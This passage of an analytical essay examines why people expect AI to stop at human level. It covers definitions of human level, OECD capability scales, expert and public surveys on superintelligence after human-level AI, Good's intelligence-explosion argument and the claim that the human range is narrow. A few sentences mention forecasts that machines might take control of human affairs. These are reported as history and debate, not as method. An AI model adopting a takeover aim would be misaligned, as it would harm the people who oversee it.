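# Why people expect AI to stop at human level, and the biases behind it

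## What "human level" means and what people expect to happen there

People have compared artificial intelligence (AI) with humans since the field began, and "human-level AI" is still a common name for the field's goal. Many also expect AI to stop improving, or at least pause, once it is as good as a person. This expectation conflates several beliefs, some much easier to defend than others.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises the governments of mostly rich countries, measures AI on scales that end at human level. It published nine of them in 2025, covering abilities from language to handling objects. Each has five levels, starting with problems that AI solved long ago. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* describes a system at level 5, the highest, as able to replicate every aspect of the corresponding human ability. *Constructing a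 framework to measure AI capabilities*, also from the OECD, gives two reasons for comparing AI with people: human abilities are fairly stable while AI tests go out of date, and policy makers can understand the comparison. The OECD mentions abilities beyond human ones only as a possible subject for "future extensions". Experts rated the best systems of November 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale, so the top level looked far off. The OECD (2026) has since mapped the scales onto occupations to estimate how exposed each one is to AI.

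The OECD's scale ends at level 5, which represents human ability, though the OECD doesn't claim that AI will stop there. A government that plans with this scale has no level for AI that surpasses humans.

### Which human, and which tasks?

Human level means performance equal to a person's, but the definition can't be applied until someone specifies which person and which tasks.

"Human level" could mean any point in a task's human range, which runs from a beginner to the best human. In chess, a typical adult loses to a decent club player, who loses to a professional, who loses to the world champion, yet all four play at a human level. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), a paper on definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with the breadth of a human mind), argues that people differ too much in schooling, culture and access to tools for "human" to be a fixed reference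 point. In *Taboo human level intelligence*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader takes the phrase to mean the average person, while another takes it to mean anywhere from the 10th to the 100th percentile. The OECD concedes that some of its scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, so level 5 is a higher bar on one scale than on another.

One remedy is to use several levels instead of one. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) grades a system's performance in steps and records separately whether its abilities are narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises the lowest step above no AI as a system equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human, and the highest as a system that outperforms every human.

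*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas, such as reasoning, memory and vision. Each area is worth 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. The standard is a single adult, and the paper explicitly excludes the combined skills of all well-educated adults. Because each area's score is capped, a model that outdoes every mathematician alive earns the same ten points for mathematics as one that has only mastered what an educated adult knows.

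Surveys of experts use different definitions again. Their usual term is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that match or beat human workers at most or all tasks, though some surveys expand HLMI as "human-level machine intelligence". AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a catalogue kept by a research group that studies AI forecasts, lists the definitions surveys have used. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked in their survey about machines that could carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. In a large 2016 survey, AI researchers estimated when unaided machines could "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A machine that only matched a typical human in most professions would meet the first definition but not the second, which requires machines to have already overtaken human workers at everything they do.

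Whether a machine counts as human-level can also depend on its cost. AI Impacts (2014) asks whether a machine that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year would qualify. It would for someone worried about what such a machine might do, but not yet for someone wondering about jobs.

A single label like "human level" fits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra badly. The *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a collection of research-level mathematics problems, and has helped to solve problems that had long been open. The FrontierMath problems come from so many specialties that it is hard to imagine any one mathematician matching that score.

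The research group Epoch AI tested AI models on office tasks from its own working week, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would grade its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an average of 65% for GPT-6 Astra. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and five other models, and none met the standard for an employee.

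*Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind paper by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts. One, which an attentive child could presumably answer, shows a picture and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The prompts are grouped into families of four close variants, and the strictest score counts a family only if the model gets it right every time. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, but it still failed nearly 8% of the families. Most wrong answers across the models were errors in visual perception.

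If a later version worked exactly as well as the staff at Epoch, it would match a trained professional at research, outperform the best human at one kind of mathematics, and do worse than a novice at some counting tasks. It would be unclear whether to call that human level.

An AI that is brilliant at mathematics but weak at vision would not count as human level by the 2016 survey's wording, because a single task that people do better is enough to disqualify it. It might count by Müller and Bostrom's, depending on how many professions resemble Epoch's. On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, its skill at mathematics could not make up for the points it lost on vision. Yet four academics from philosophy, computer science and linguistics, Eddy Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that the language models of that time had already reached human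 level. According to an account by Johnson, of the University of California, San Diego, they require adequate conversation and then expert work such as olympiad medals and doctoral-level problem solving, but they do not require a machine to surpass humanity.

Averaging the scores doesn't settle the matter either. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that any formula for combining the scores has to weight the tasks, and that a different but equally plausible weighting will give a very different total. They also deny that intelligence has a single scale at all. We can only say that the imagined system does Epoch's work at a professional level.

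The phrase "human level" can mislead even when the speaker means something definite by it. If a machine counts as human-level only once it equals people at everything, its other skills will have kept improving while its weakest one caught up. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, complains that the term suggests a machine equal to people, when we would normally call the first machine to qualify extremely superhuman. Under that definition, there may never be a moment of parity for AI to stop at.

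"Superhuman" here means better than the best human at a stated task, so a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic. A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including the design of machines. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* formally defined the current term.

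### The ceiling, the pause and the unexamined endpoint

The strongest form of the expectation is the ceiling belief, that AI cannot exceed human level. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) asked, "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?" He argues that every physical quantity we know of is finite, so intelligence is presumably finite too, and that nobody has shown its limit lies far above ours. This is a fair argument that intelligence has some limit, but the essay gives no reason for putting that limit at human level. Kelly also grants that machines already beat us in particular dimensions, and denies only that any one machine will outperform us at everything we do.

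A more everyday version is based on what AI learns from. *The 'Hapsburg AI' effect*, a 2026 consumer technology article in Tom's Guide, asks whether AI that learns from human-created data can ever exceed human knowledge. The OECD more bluntly described the language models of 2024 as "unable to generate outputs substantially distinct from existing human knowledge".

The evidence that would count against a ceiling depends on how broad the claimed ceiling is. For a single task, one clear superhuman performance is enough, and chess programs achieved that long ago. The version about data becomes doubtful once a model finds a proof that no human had written down, although it matters how much of the work the human collaborators did. The broadest version, that no single system will surpass the best people across nearly all intellectual work, could be refuted only by a system that did so. It would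 be supported if AI matched the best humans and more computing power and training then brought no improvement on tasks where better performance is possible.

The pause belief is more modest. People who hold it accept that AI will exceed us eventually, but expect it to stay near human level for a long time first. *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026), a post on the personal blog Morning Coffee, describes a current debate over whether AI will reach "a plateau around the same level as humans". A plateau could be temporary or permanent, so people who expect one may hold either belief.

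Testing whether AI progress pauses at human level means timing how long machines take to cross the human range, which requires an agreed starting point. The time it takes to beat the world's best will be longer if it's measured from when a machine matches a typical adult than from when it matches a trained professional. The test also needs a set number for how long counts as "long", because otherwise a believer can always ask for another year. If machines cross the range quickly on task after task and keep improving afterward, that would count heavily against the belief in a pause.

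Another case is the unexamined endpoint, a plan or forecast that ends at human level without any claim about what follows. Because it makes no such claim, no AI result can prove it false, but a plan becomes inadequate if systems pass human level within the years it is supposed to cover. The OECD's scale is one example. The score of Hendrycks and colleagues is arguably another, since it stops at 100% even though their definition covers an AI that can "match or exceed" an educated adult. The criticism is unfair to people who considered what comes next and left it out for a reason. It applies only mildly to the OECD, which had a reason and mentioned extensions.

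People often mix these up with the claim that AI will never reach human level. Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face told the news agency AFP in late 2024 that the pursuit of AGI "has always been unrealistic" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Is artificial intelligence's meteoric rise beginning to slow?*). The 2025 headline of Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* is a narrower claim, about the current type of model only. Neither claim implies that anything about human level itself would stop AI from improving. A machine that reached human level would immediately refute the claim that AI never will, but for a while it would seem to support the belief that AI stops there.

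Neither belief is the same as saying that AI progress is slowing in general. AI could pass human level slowly without pausing there, or in principle reach it quickly and then stop. Recent evidence is against a slowdown. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, above what an earlier trend would have predicted. However, the index ranks models against one another, so a record on it doesn't show how they compare with people.

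### When a belief is a bias

Writers on this subject accuse each other of bias. Morning Coffee calls counting on a plateau "fundamentally anthropocentric" and notes that people once thought the universe revolved around the Earth. Kevin Kelly, arguing the other way, likens the expectation of a superhuman AI takeover to a religious belief. Each may be right about where the other side's belief comes from, but neither has shown it, and a belief that comes from bias can still be true.

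A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgment in one direction, measured against some standard of correctness. A belief can be false without being biased. A reader who trusted the OECD's experts in 2025 could reasonably have concluded that language models would not help to settle open problems in mathematics, a belief that had proved false by the end of 2026. A biased belief can also turn out to be true. If someone insists that no machine will ever write a great novel because the thought is unbearable, their belief is biased even if no machine ever does, because they would have held it whatever the evidence.

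The cleaner way to show a bias is to ask a question with a known answer. For example, a sum of money that grows by 7% a year will be about 7.6 times as large after 30 years. When most people guess far too low and hardly anyone guesses too high, their errors lean in one direction. Where nobody knows the answer, an experimenter can compare conditions instead, for example by giving two groups the same poem to judge and telling one group that a person wrote it and the other that a machine did. If both groups were asked only about the quality of the words, the label should make no difference. If it does, at least one group is wrong, though we cannot tell which from the experiment.

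Both methods are hard to apply to expectations about the future of AI, because nobody can yet check whether a belief about 2050 is right. A single failed forecast proves little, since things that a good forecaster calls 20% likely should happen one time in five. A long run of forecasts that all miss in the same direction is better evidence of bias, whether they are too cautious or too optimistic. AI Impacts suspects that AGI researchers lean towards dates that are too early, because optimists are more likely to choose the field and because people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take.

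Anthropocentrism, one suspected source of bias, is the use of humans as the measure of intelligence in general. Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask, "Why aren't apes the standard for AGI?" They observe that a human standard gives weight to what our species does well, such as learning language, and little to what it does badly, such as holding many things in mind at once. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) similarly objects that a definition aimed only at humanity cannot be called general. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so one has to start with them. For some purposes that is plainly right, since anyone who wants to know which jobs a machine could do has to compare it with the people who do them.

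Anthropomorphism is attributing human traits, or a human pattern of strengths and weaknesses, to something that is not human. A person who can do research mathematics can also count mugs, so an observer who watches Astra do the mathematics may assume that it can count mugs too. The same habit can lead someone who sees the model miscount to decide that the mathematics must have been a trick.

Anthropocentrism here means measuring AI by human abilities, while anthropomorphism means imagining AI as humanlike. Either can lead people to expect AI to stop at human level. When human ability is the top of the scale, it is easy to forget that AI could go beyond it. And someone who imagines AI as humanlike may expect all its abilities to reach human level together, like those of a child growing up. But a person can have either habit without the other. The OECD measures AI by human abilities and still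 warns that it will advance unevenly, far ahead in some areas and behind in others. Someone who expects machines to far surpass us may still imagine them as proud, jealous and hungry for power.

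## How human level became the goal, and what people say comes after it

People were measuring machines against humans before the term "artificial intelligence" existed. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes of questions.

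The Turing test rewards a machine for seeming human. The machine gains nothing by being better than a person at anything, and it loses if the difference shows. In one of Turing's examples, the machine has to add 34,957 and 70,764. It waits about thirty seconds and gives an answer that is 100 too low. Turing explains later in his paper that perfect arithmetic would give the machine away, so it should make mistakes on purpose.

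Turing thought passing his test would be enough to show that a machine could think, but he accepted that a machine might think in a quite different way and fail. He also didn't expect machines to stop at human level. In a 1951 lecture he said that once machines had begun to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He pointed out that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, and he expected them to take control eventually.

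The field got its name from a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, written by John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes the proposal's central conjecture, that a machine could in principle simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". The proposal described the problem of AI as making a machine behave in ways we would call intelligent in a human. Building a machine that could do everything a person can do would completely solve that problem. But the proposal also listed self-improvement as a research topic, and the four thought a truly intelligent machine would probably attempt it.

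In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that the pioneers of AI believed human-level AI was close but "mostly did not contemplate the possibility of greater-than-human AI". For example, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but his prediction didn't cover machines that could do more.

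Other evidence fits Bostrom's claim less well. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away, and that it would reach genius level a few months later. (Minsky later disputed the quotation.) In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists, asking them among other things about the risk that intelligent machines would take over human affairs. Müller and Bostrom report that about half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. A machine wouldn't have to be cleverer than us to take over, but these scientists had clearly thought about what might happen after the research succeeded. Bostrom based his claim on his impression of what the pioneers wrote, and nobody seems to have checked it with a count.

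### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The clearest exception is I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. His 1965 paper on the "ultraintelligent machine" argues roughly as follows:

1. Suppose people build a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
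3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. Those machines can do the same in turn, and human intelligence is soon left far behind.

Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Writers still repeat that line, as *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) does. They often leave out his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

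The argument starts from a machine that is already far more intelligent than us, so it doesn't explain how AI would get there from human level. Müller and Bostrom describe a version that does, in which people create a machine at "roughly human level" and the machine then creates something more intelligent. For this to work, the machine has to match the people who do AI research, because a typical adult can't design an AI system and a machine with exactly the same abilities couldn't either.

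Step 4 is also weaker than it looks. Suppose the first redesign improves a machine by 10 points on some scale, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never reaches 20, however many redesigns there are. If each redesign adds at least as much as the last, there is no such limit. The argument doesn't show which case applies, though Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen.

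### Human level as the definition of AGI

The early promises failed, and most researchers moved on to narrower problems. By the early 2010s, according to Müller and Bostrom, most of the field treated general AI only as a long-term guiding idea. A small minority still pursued it directly, usually under the name artificial general intelligence.

Most definitions of general intelligence in machines kept humans as the target. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell defined general intelligence in 1976 as the same scope of intelligence that we see in human action. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the share of human jobs that machines could do. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

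OpenAI's definition sets a minimum, so it covers both a system that barely qualifies and one far beyond any human. A company that adopts the definition as its goal meets that goal as soon as the first qualifying system works.

Google DeepMind's 2023 paper "Levels of AGI" sorts AI systems into five grades, the highest of which is superhuman. The lowest, "emerging," begins at the level of unskilled humans. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone, and if it is also general, it counts as artificial superintelligence. The paper rated some narrow systems superhuman, such as the chess program Stockfish, but rated the general chatbots of the time only emerging. This scale improves on those that end at human level, but four of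 its five grades divide up the human range, and a system slightly better than the best human gets the same grade as one that is vastly better.

In 2007, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence without mentioning people, as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To score an agent, one would add up its expected reward in every environment that a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler ones. Humans have no special place on this scale. But no general procedure exists for finding how simple an environment is, so nobody can calculate the score exactly, and it is much easier to compare a machine with an office worker.

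Some companies have since stated a goal beyond human level. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the company was beginning to aim past AGI, at superintelligence, and that summer Meta named its new AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs.

### What AI researchers expect after human level

Müller and Bostrom were among the first to ask experts what would come next. In 2012 and 2013 they sent a questionnaire to four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek association for AI, and 100 of the most-cited authors in the field. They avoided the phrase "human-level", which they thought would provoke resistance, and asked about HLMI instead, with a typical human as the standard. (One expert still wrote back to object that they couldn't say what a typical human was.)

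Respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, then estimate the chance that machines would greatly surpass "every human in most professions" within two years and within thirty years of its arrival. The median estimates were 10% for two years and 75% for thirty.

Participants in the AGI conferences raised the second figure considerably. They supplied 72 of the 170 responses and gave a median of 90%, while no other group's median was above 60%. The most-cited authors gave medians of 5% and 50%. Only 29 of the 100 replied, so a few more answers could have changed those medians. This group is still a better guide to mainstream opinion than the AGI group, because Müller and Bostrom chose its members for their citations and not for their interest in general AI. Many conference participants also knew the two researchers, who had organised or hosted the events. The invitation said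 Bostrom would use the results in a book about superintelligence, which may have attracted people who took the idea seriously.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of a broader group, everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before. Of those contacted, 352 people (21%) replied. The researchers again told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist, and asked how likely it was that machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" would follow (the exact question is in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2016). The median answers were 10% within two years and 50% within thirty. Answers varied widely, with the middle half of those to the two-year question running from 1% to 25%.

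The group repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The medians were now 10% and 60%. The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants, but each saw only some of the questions, and 282 answered this one, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

| Survey | Respondents | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI (median) | Within 30 years (median) |
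|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | All four groups | 10% | 75% |
| | AGI conferences | 15% | 90% |
| | Philosophy and theory of AI | 10% | 60% |
| | Greek AI association | 5% | 55% |
| | Most-cited authors | 5% | 50% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Machine learning researchers | 10% | 50% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 and 2023 | AI researchers | 10% | 60% |

ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In that time, the date by which researchers gave HLMI an even chance of arriving moved thirteen years closer, from 2060 to 2047, but their median answers about what would follow it didn't change.

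The rows of the table are less comparable than they look, because the two teams asked about different stretches of progress. Müller and Bostrom asked about the move from a machine that equals a typical human in most professions to one far beyond the best human. The later surveys start above human level, with HLMI that already does every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their endpoint is also different, because "vastly better" could mean "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". Someone who believed that machines would never do better work than the best people, but would one day do it for a thousandth of the price, could honestly have answered 100%.

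Müller and Bostrom's question is therefore the better test of whether people believe AI will stop at human level. Anyone certain that AI cannot exceed that level should have answered 0%, yet at least half of the respondents in every group gave a probability of 50% or more for the thirty-year period. The overall mean was 62%, well below the median, so some people did give far lower figures.

In 2016, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a senior group, when we would achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. *Walsh 2017 Survey*, a page that also summarises other polls, reports that 67% expected it in more than 25 years. Etzioni's own article on the poll reports 80 replies, a quarter of which were "never".

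Even that quarter probably overstates the ceiling belief, because people who thought machines would never reach human level would also have answered "never". At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, 41% of the 123 participants who were surveyed said machines would never be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. So the ceiling belief was a minority view among experts, and quite possibly a small one.

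It is harder to count how many people expect a pause, because the answer depends on how long a pause has to last. A researcher who gave both of the 2023 median answers would see a 10% chance of vastly better machines within two years of HLMI, a 50% chance that they take between two and thirty years, and a 40% chance that they take longer or never come. This researcher expects a pause if two years near human level is long enough to count, but thinks one is less likely than not if it has to last thirty years. In 2013, the most-cited authors were evenly split even at thirty years.

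Researchers who thought AI was unlikely to be vastly better than humans within two years of HLMI didn't necessarily expect progress to stall. If AI improved steadily after HLMI, it might be clearly better than the best humans within two years, but not vastly better. A researcher who expected this would answer "10%" without expecting any pause. Many experts doubted there would be a sudden leap, and some of them presumably expected a pause, but the surveys don't show which ones.

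In 2009, the researchers Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel asked 21 people at an AGI conference when AI would reach several milestones. The respondents gave an even chance that a machine would pass the school exams of a nine-year-old by 2030, pass the Turing test by 2040 and do Nobel-level research by 2045. On those dates, a machine would need only five years to go from passing as a person in conversation to matching some of the best scientists alive. However, the sample was very small and made up of enthusiasts.

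Grace and colleagues also asked about a quantitative version of Good's argument, in which technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years if AI systems do nearly all research and development. In 2023, 29% of the 299 people who saw this question thought the argument was likely to be broadly correct, 47% thought it was unlikely to be, and 24% thought the chances were about even. The 2016 results were much the same.

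The exact percentages deserve little weight, because the wording of a question can greatly change the answers. In the 2016 survey, researchers who were asked directly gave a median chance of 10% that HLMI would arrive within twenty years. Others first answered questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then gave the chance that machines could do all jobs. Their median was 0.01%, a thousand times lower, for nearly the same event. Grace and colleagues used only one wording to ask about vastly better machines, so we don't know how much a different wording would have changed those answers.

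*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that these surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. Only 15% of those contacted in 2023 took part. In *FAQ*, a 2025 defence of the surveys' methods, Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that participants were paid, and that nearly everyone who started the survey finished it. This makes a large bias less likely. But highly cited researchers were about a third less likely than others to take part, and in Müller and Bostrom's survey they were the most cautious group. If they were also more cautious in 2023, the 60% may be slightly too high.

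These answers are also old by the standards of the field. Grace's article mentions a further survey from 2024, with results "coming soon". The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts, and forecasters with strong track records, raised their expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. The institute's scale for this question ranks technologies by their effect on society, from credit cards at level 7 to the rise of humans at level 10, and doesn't refer to human ability. This avoids having to define human level, but it can't show whether anyone expects AI to pause there.

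### What the public expects

The public seems no more likely than the experts to expect AI to stop at human level. TruePublica's *How intelligent do Brits think robots are* (2023), which reposted YouGov polling figures, reports that in October 2023, 50% of Britons thought robots would be able to develop higher intelligence than humans, and 19% thought they would not. In another British poll by YouGov, 21% said robots had already overtaken humans, 38% said they would in time, and 20% said they never would. Among people over 55, 26% said never, about twice the share among those under 25.

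The word "robots" may have made some people think of robot vacuum cleaners. The "never" answers are also as ambiguous as Etzioni's. Our World in Data's *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future* (2026) gives the wording of YouGov's American version, in which one option is that robots will "never be able to develop higher levels of intelligence than humans". That covers people who expect robots to match human intelligence and stop there, as well as people who expect them to remain far below it. YouGov's own article on the British poll leaves out the first group, describing those who chose "never" as thinking that robots won't reach human levels. So at most a fifth of Britons believed that robots would stop at human level, and the true share was probably well below that.

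Only one of these polls provides much evidence about whether people expect a pause. Public First, another polling company, found that 55% of Americans believed AI would reach a human level of intelligence by the end of the 2030s, and that they expected it to be significantly more intelligent by the end of the 2040s. The gap of about ten years could reflect an expected pause or how long people think steady progress takes.

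Many Americans believe AI already thinks at least as well as the average person. In YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?*, a poll from July 2026, 33% said AI thinks better than the average person, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. The answers depended on whom AI was compared with. Those who thought AI better outnumbered those who thought it worse by 4 points when the comparison was with the average person, but by 13 points when it was with Democrats and 15 when it was with Republicans. Some of these answers presumably express dislike of a party rather than a judgment about intelligence. Americans also rated AI well above humans at factual questions but below them at creative ones.

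### People who haven't thought about it

None of these surveys can show whether a respondent had assumed, without thinking about it, that AI would stop at human level. Someone who has never considered what follows human-level AI starts to when they read the question, and the number they enter a few seconds later looks the same as one that somebody else has believed for twenty years.

Many respondents, all of whom had published at the field's leading conferences, seem to have been in this position. In the 2016 survey, a third of the researchers said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the easier question of when HLMI might arrive. In 2023, only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI.

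Some surveys about human-level AI don't ask whether machines would improve beyond that level, and this omission may be more revealing than the answers. In 2018 the research group GovAI asked 2,000 Americans to forecast when machines would beat the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports a median chance of 54% by 2028 and 88% by 2068. It also covers whether people supported building such machines and whether they expected the long-run effects to be good or bad, but not whether the machines would go on improving. The three questions that Müller and Bostrom reproduce from the 2006 conference also go no further than simulating human thought.

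A better survey would avoid mentioning human-level AI. It could ask people to describe an ordinary working day in 2060. Researchers could then count how many of those who include machines as good as people also include machines that are better.

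## The everyday scale of intelligence and the argument that the human range is narrow

People may seldom think about intelligence beyond the human kind because they have never met any. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about superintelligent AI, argues in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* that we picture a scale of intelligence running from the "village idiot" to Einstein because we deal only with other humans in daily life. His own scale extends far beyond Einstein. A mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near its low end, with the two humans side by side.

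He puts the two humans so close together because their brains are similar in design. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he supposes that only "engine tweaks" separate them, while the difference in design between the village idiot and a chimpanzee is far larger.

When Yudkowsky showed this scale at the 2006 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that "Einstein should be way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap. He had been reading about planet-sized computers since he was twelve and expected to find those on the right. He admits that this is generalising from fiction.

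Hofstadter's remark may only have meant that Einstein was a long way from the village idiot, not that nothing could lie beyond Einstein. Yudkowsky also describes a scale that the researcher Carl Shulman had noticed among academics. It evenly spaces a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot, an average human, a college professor, a "transhuman" (a technologically enhanced person) and Einstein, and it too continues past Einstein. Someone who thinks this way can accept that AI will pass Einstein, but will expect it to take twice as long to get from village idiot to Einstein as from mouse to village idiot. These are anecdotes, and experiments on how people generalise from human ability are better evidence of how they picture machines.

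The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the longer scale to a much larger audience. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) compares AI progress to a train that "might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station". In his 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, he describes AI taking many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee, and more again to reach the village idiot, then passing the physicist Ed Witten "a few moments later".

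### Room above humans and a quick crossing

Bostrom's train metaphor combines two claims. One is that the track continues well beyond the station, so AI has plenty of room to improve above human level, which contradicts the ceiling belief. The other is that the train will pass through the station quickly, which contradicts the pause belief.

In the talk, Bostrom argues from physics that intelligence can exceed the human level, an argument that doesn't depend on how much people differ from each other. A neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while a transistor switches billions of times. Signals travel along nerves at 100 metres a second at most, but computers can send them at the speed of light. A brain has to fit inside a skull, while a computer can fill a warehouse. These differences at least partly answer Kevin Kelly's question about what evidence we have that humans are not the limit,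 though faster hardware doesn't guarantee better ideas. Still, a machine that thought exactly like a good engineer, but a thousand times faster, would finish the same work sooner than any human engineer.

Yudkowsky adds that human brains evolved for hunting and for arguing over who gets the meat, and that science is too recent to have shaped them. It would be a strange coincidence if they were also the best possible brains for physics. Multiplying two three-digit numbers in our heads takes all our concentration. If an important insight takes five minutes to have, a person could have 5,760 of them in a month of waking hours, but nobody has nearly that many.

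But AI could have all this room and still cross the human range slowly. Suppose that on some scale the least able person scores 100, the most able scores 200, and the highest possible score is 10,000. An AI that gains two points a year would take fifty years to get from the least able person to the most able, and nearly all of the scale would still be above it. An AI could also cross the human range in a week and then get stuck at 210.

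In his essay, Yudkowsky argues that there is room for intelligence above the human level, but he doesn't estimate how quickly AI would cross the human range. In 2025 he conceded that he had underestimated how long AI would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein, but this doesn't affect his claim that there is room above humans.

### The argument for a quick crossing

The argument that AI will cross the human range quickly goes roughly like this:

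1. Human brains are nearly alike, compared with the brains of other animals and with other possible minds.
2. Minds with nearly the same design are close together in ability.
3. The human range is therefore narrow.
4. AI will therefore cross it quickly.

The blogger Scott Alexander illustrated the argument with hypothetical dates in a 2017 post, *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. A forecaster who expects AI to reach the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030 might predict that it will reach the level of an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. If the human range is as narrow as the argument claims, AI could match the average person on January 1, 2040, and Einstein the next day.

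AI needn't speed up for this to happen. The Wikipedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* quotes him as saying that AI could seem to leap ahead "purely as the result of anthropomorphism". The leap would look large because we think of the village idiot and Einstein as far apart. (Anthropocentrism might be the better word, since the mistake is to let humans set both ends of the scale.)

The claim that human brains are nearly alike is the least controversial part of the argument. Yudkowsky's list of three brain parts does little to support it, though, because chimpanzees and mice have all three as well. Alexander looked at brain size instead. In a sample of 46 adult men, brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzee brains range from about 275 to 500. The largest and smallest of the men's brains differ by 450 cubic centimetres, not much less than the 550 between the smallest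 man's brain and the largest chimpanzee's. But Alexander treats brain size as a very weak guide to intelligence.

The inference from similar brains to similar ability is much weaker, and one of Bostrom's own examples counts against it. In his talk, he compares Witten with Kanzi, a bonobo who learned about 200 symbols. Bostrom says their brains are basically the same apart from size and perhaps a few tricks in the wiring. The differences can't be very complicated, because their last common ancestor lived only 250,000 generations ago and complicated mechanisms take a long time to evolve. If such minor changes can separate a bonobo from a string theorist, even smaller ones might produce a large difference in ability between two humans.

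### How much people differ

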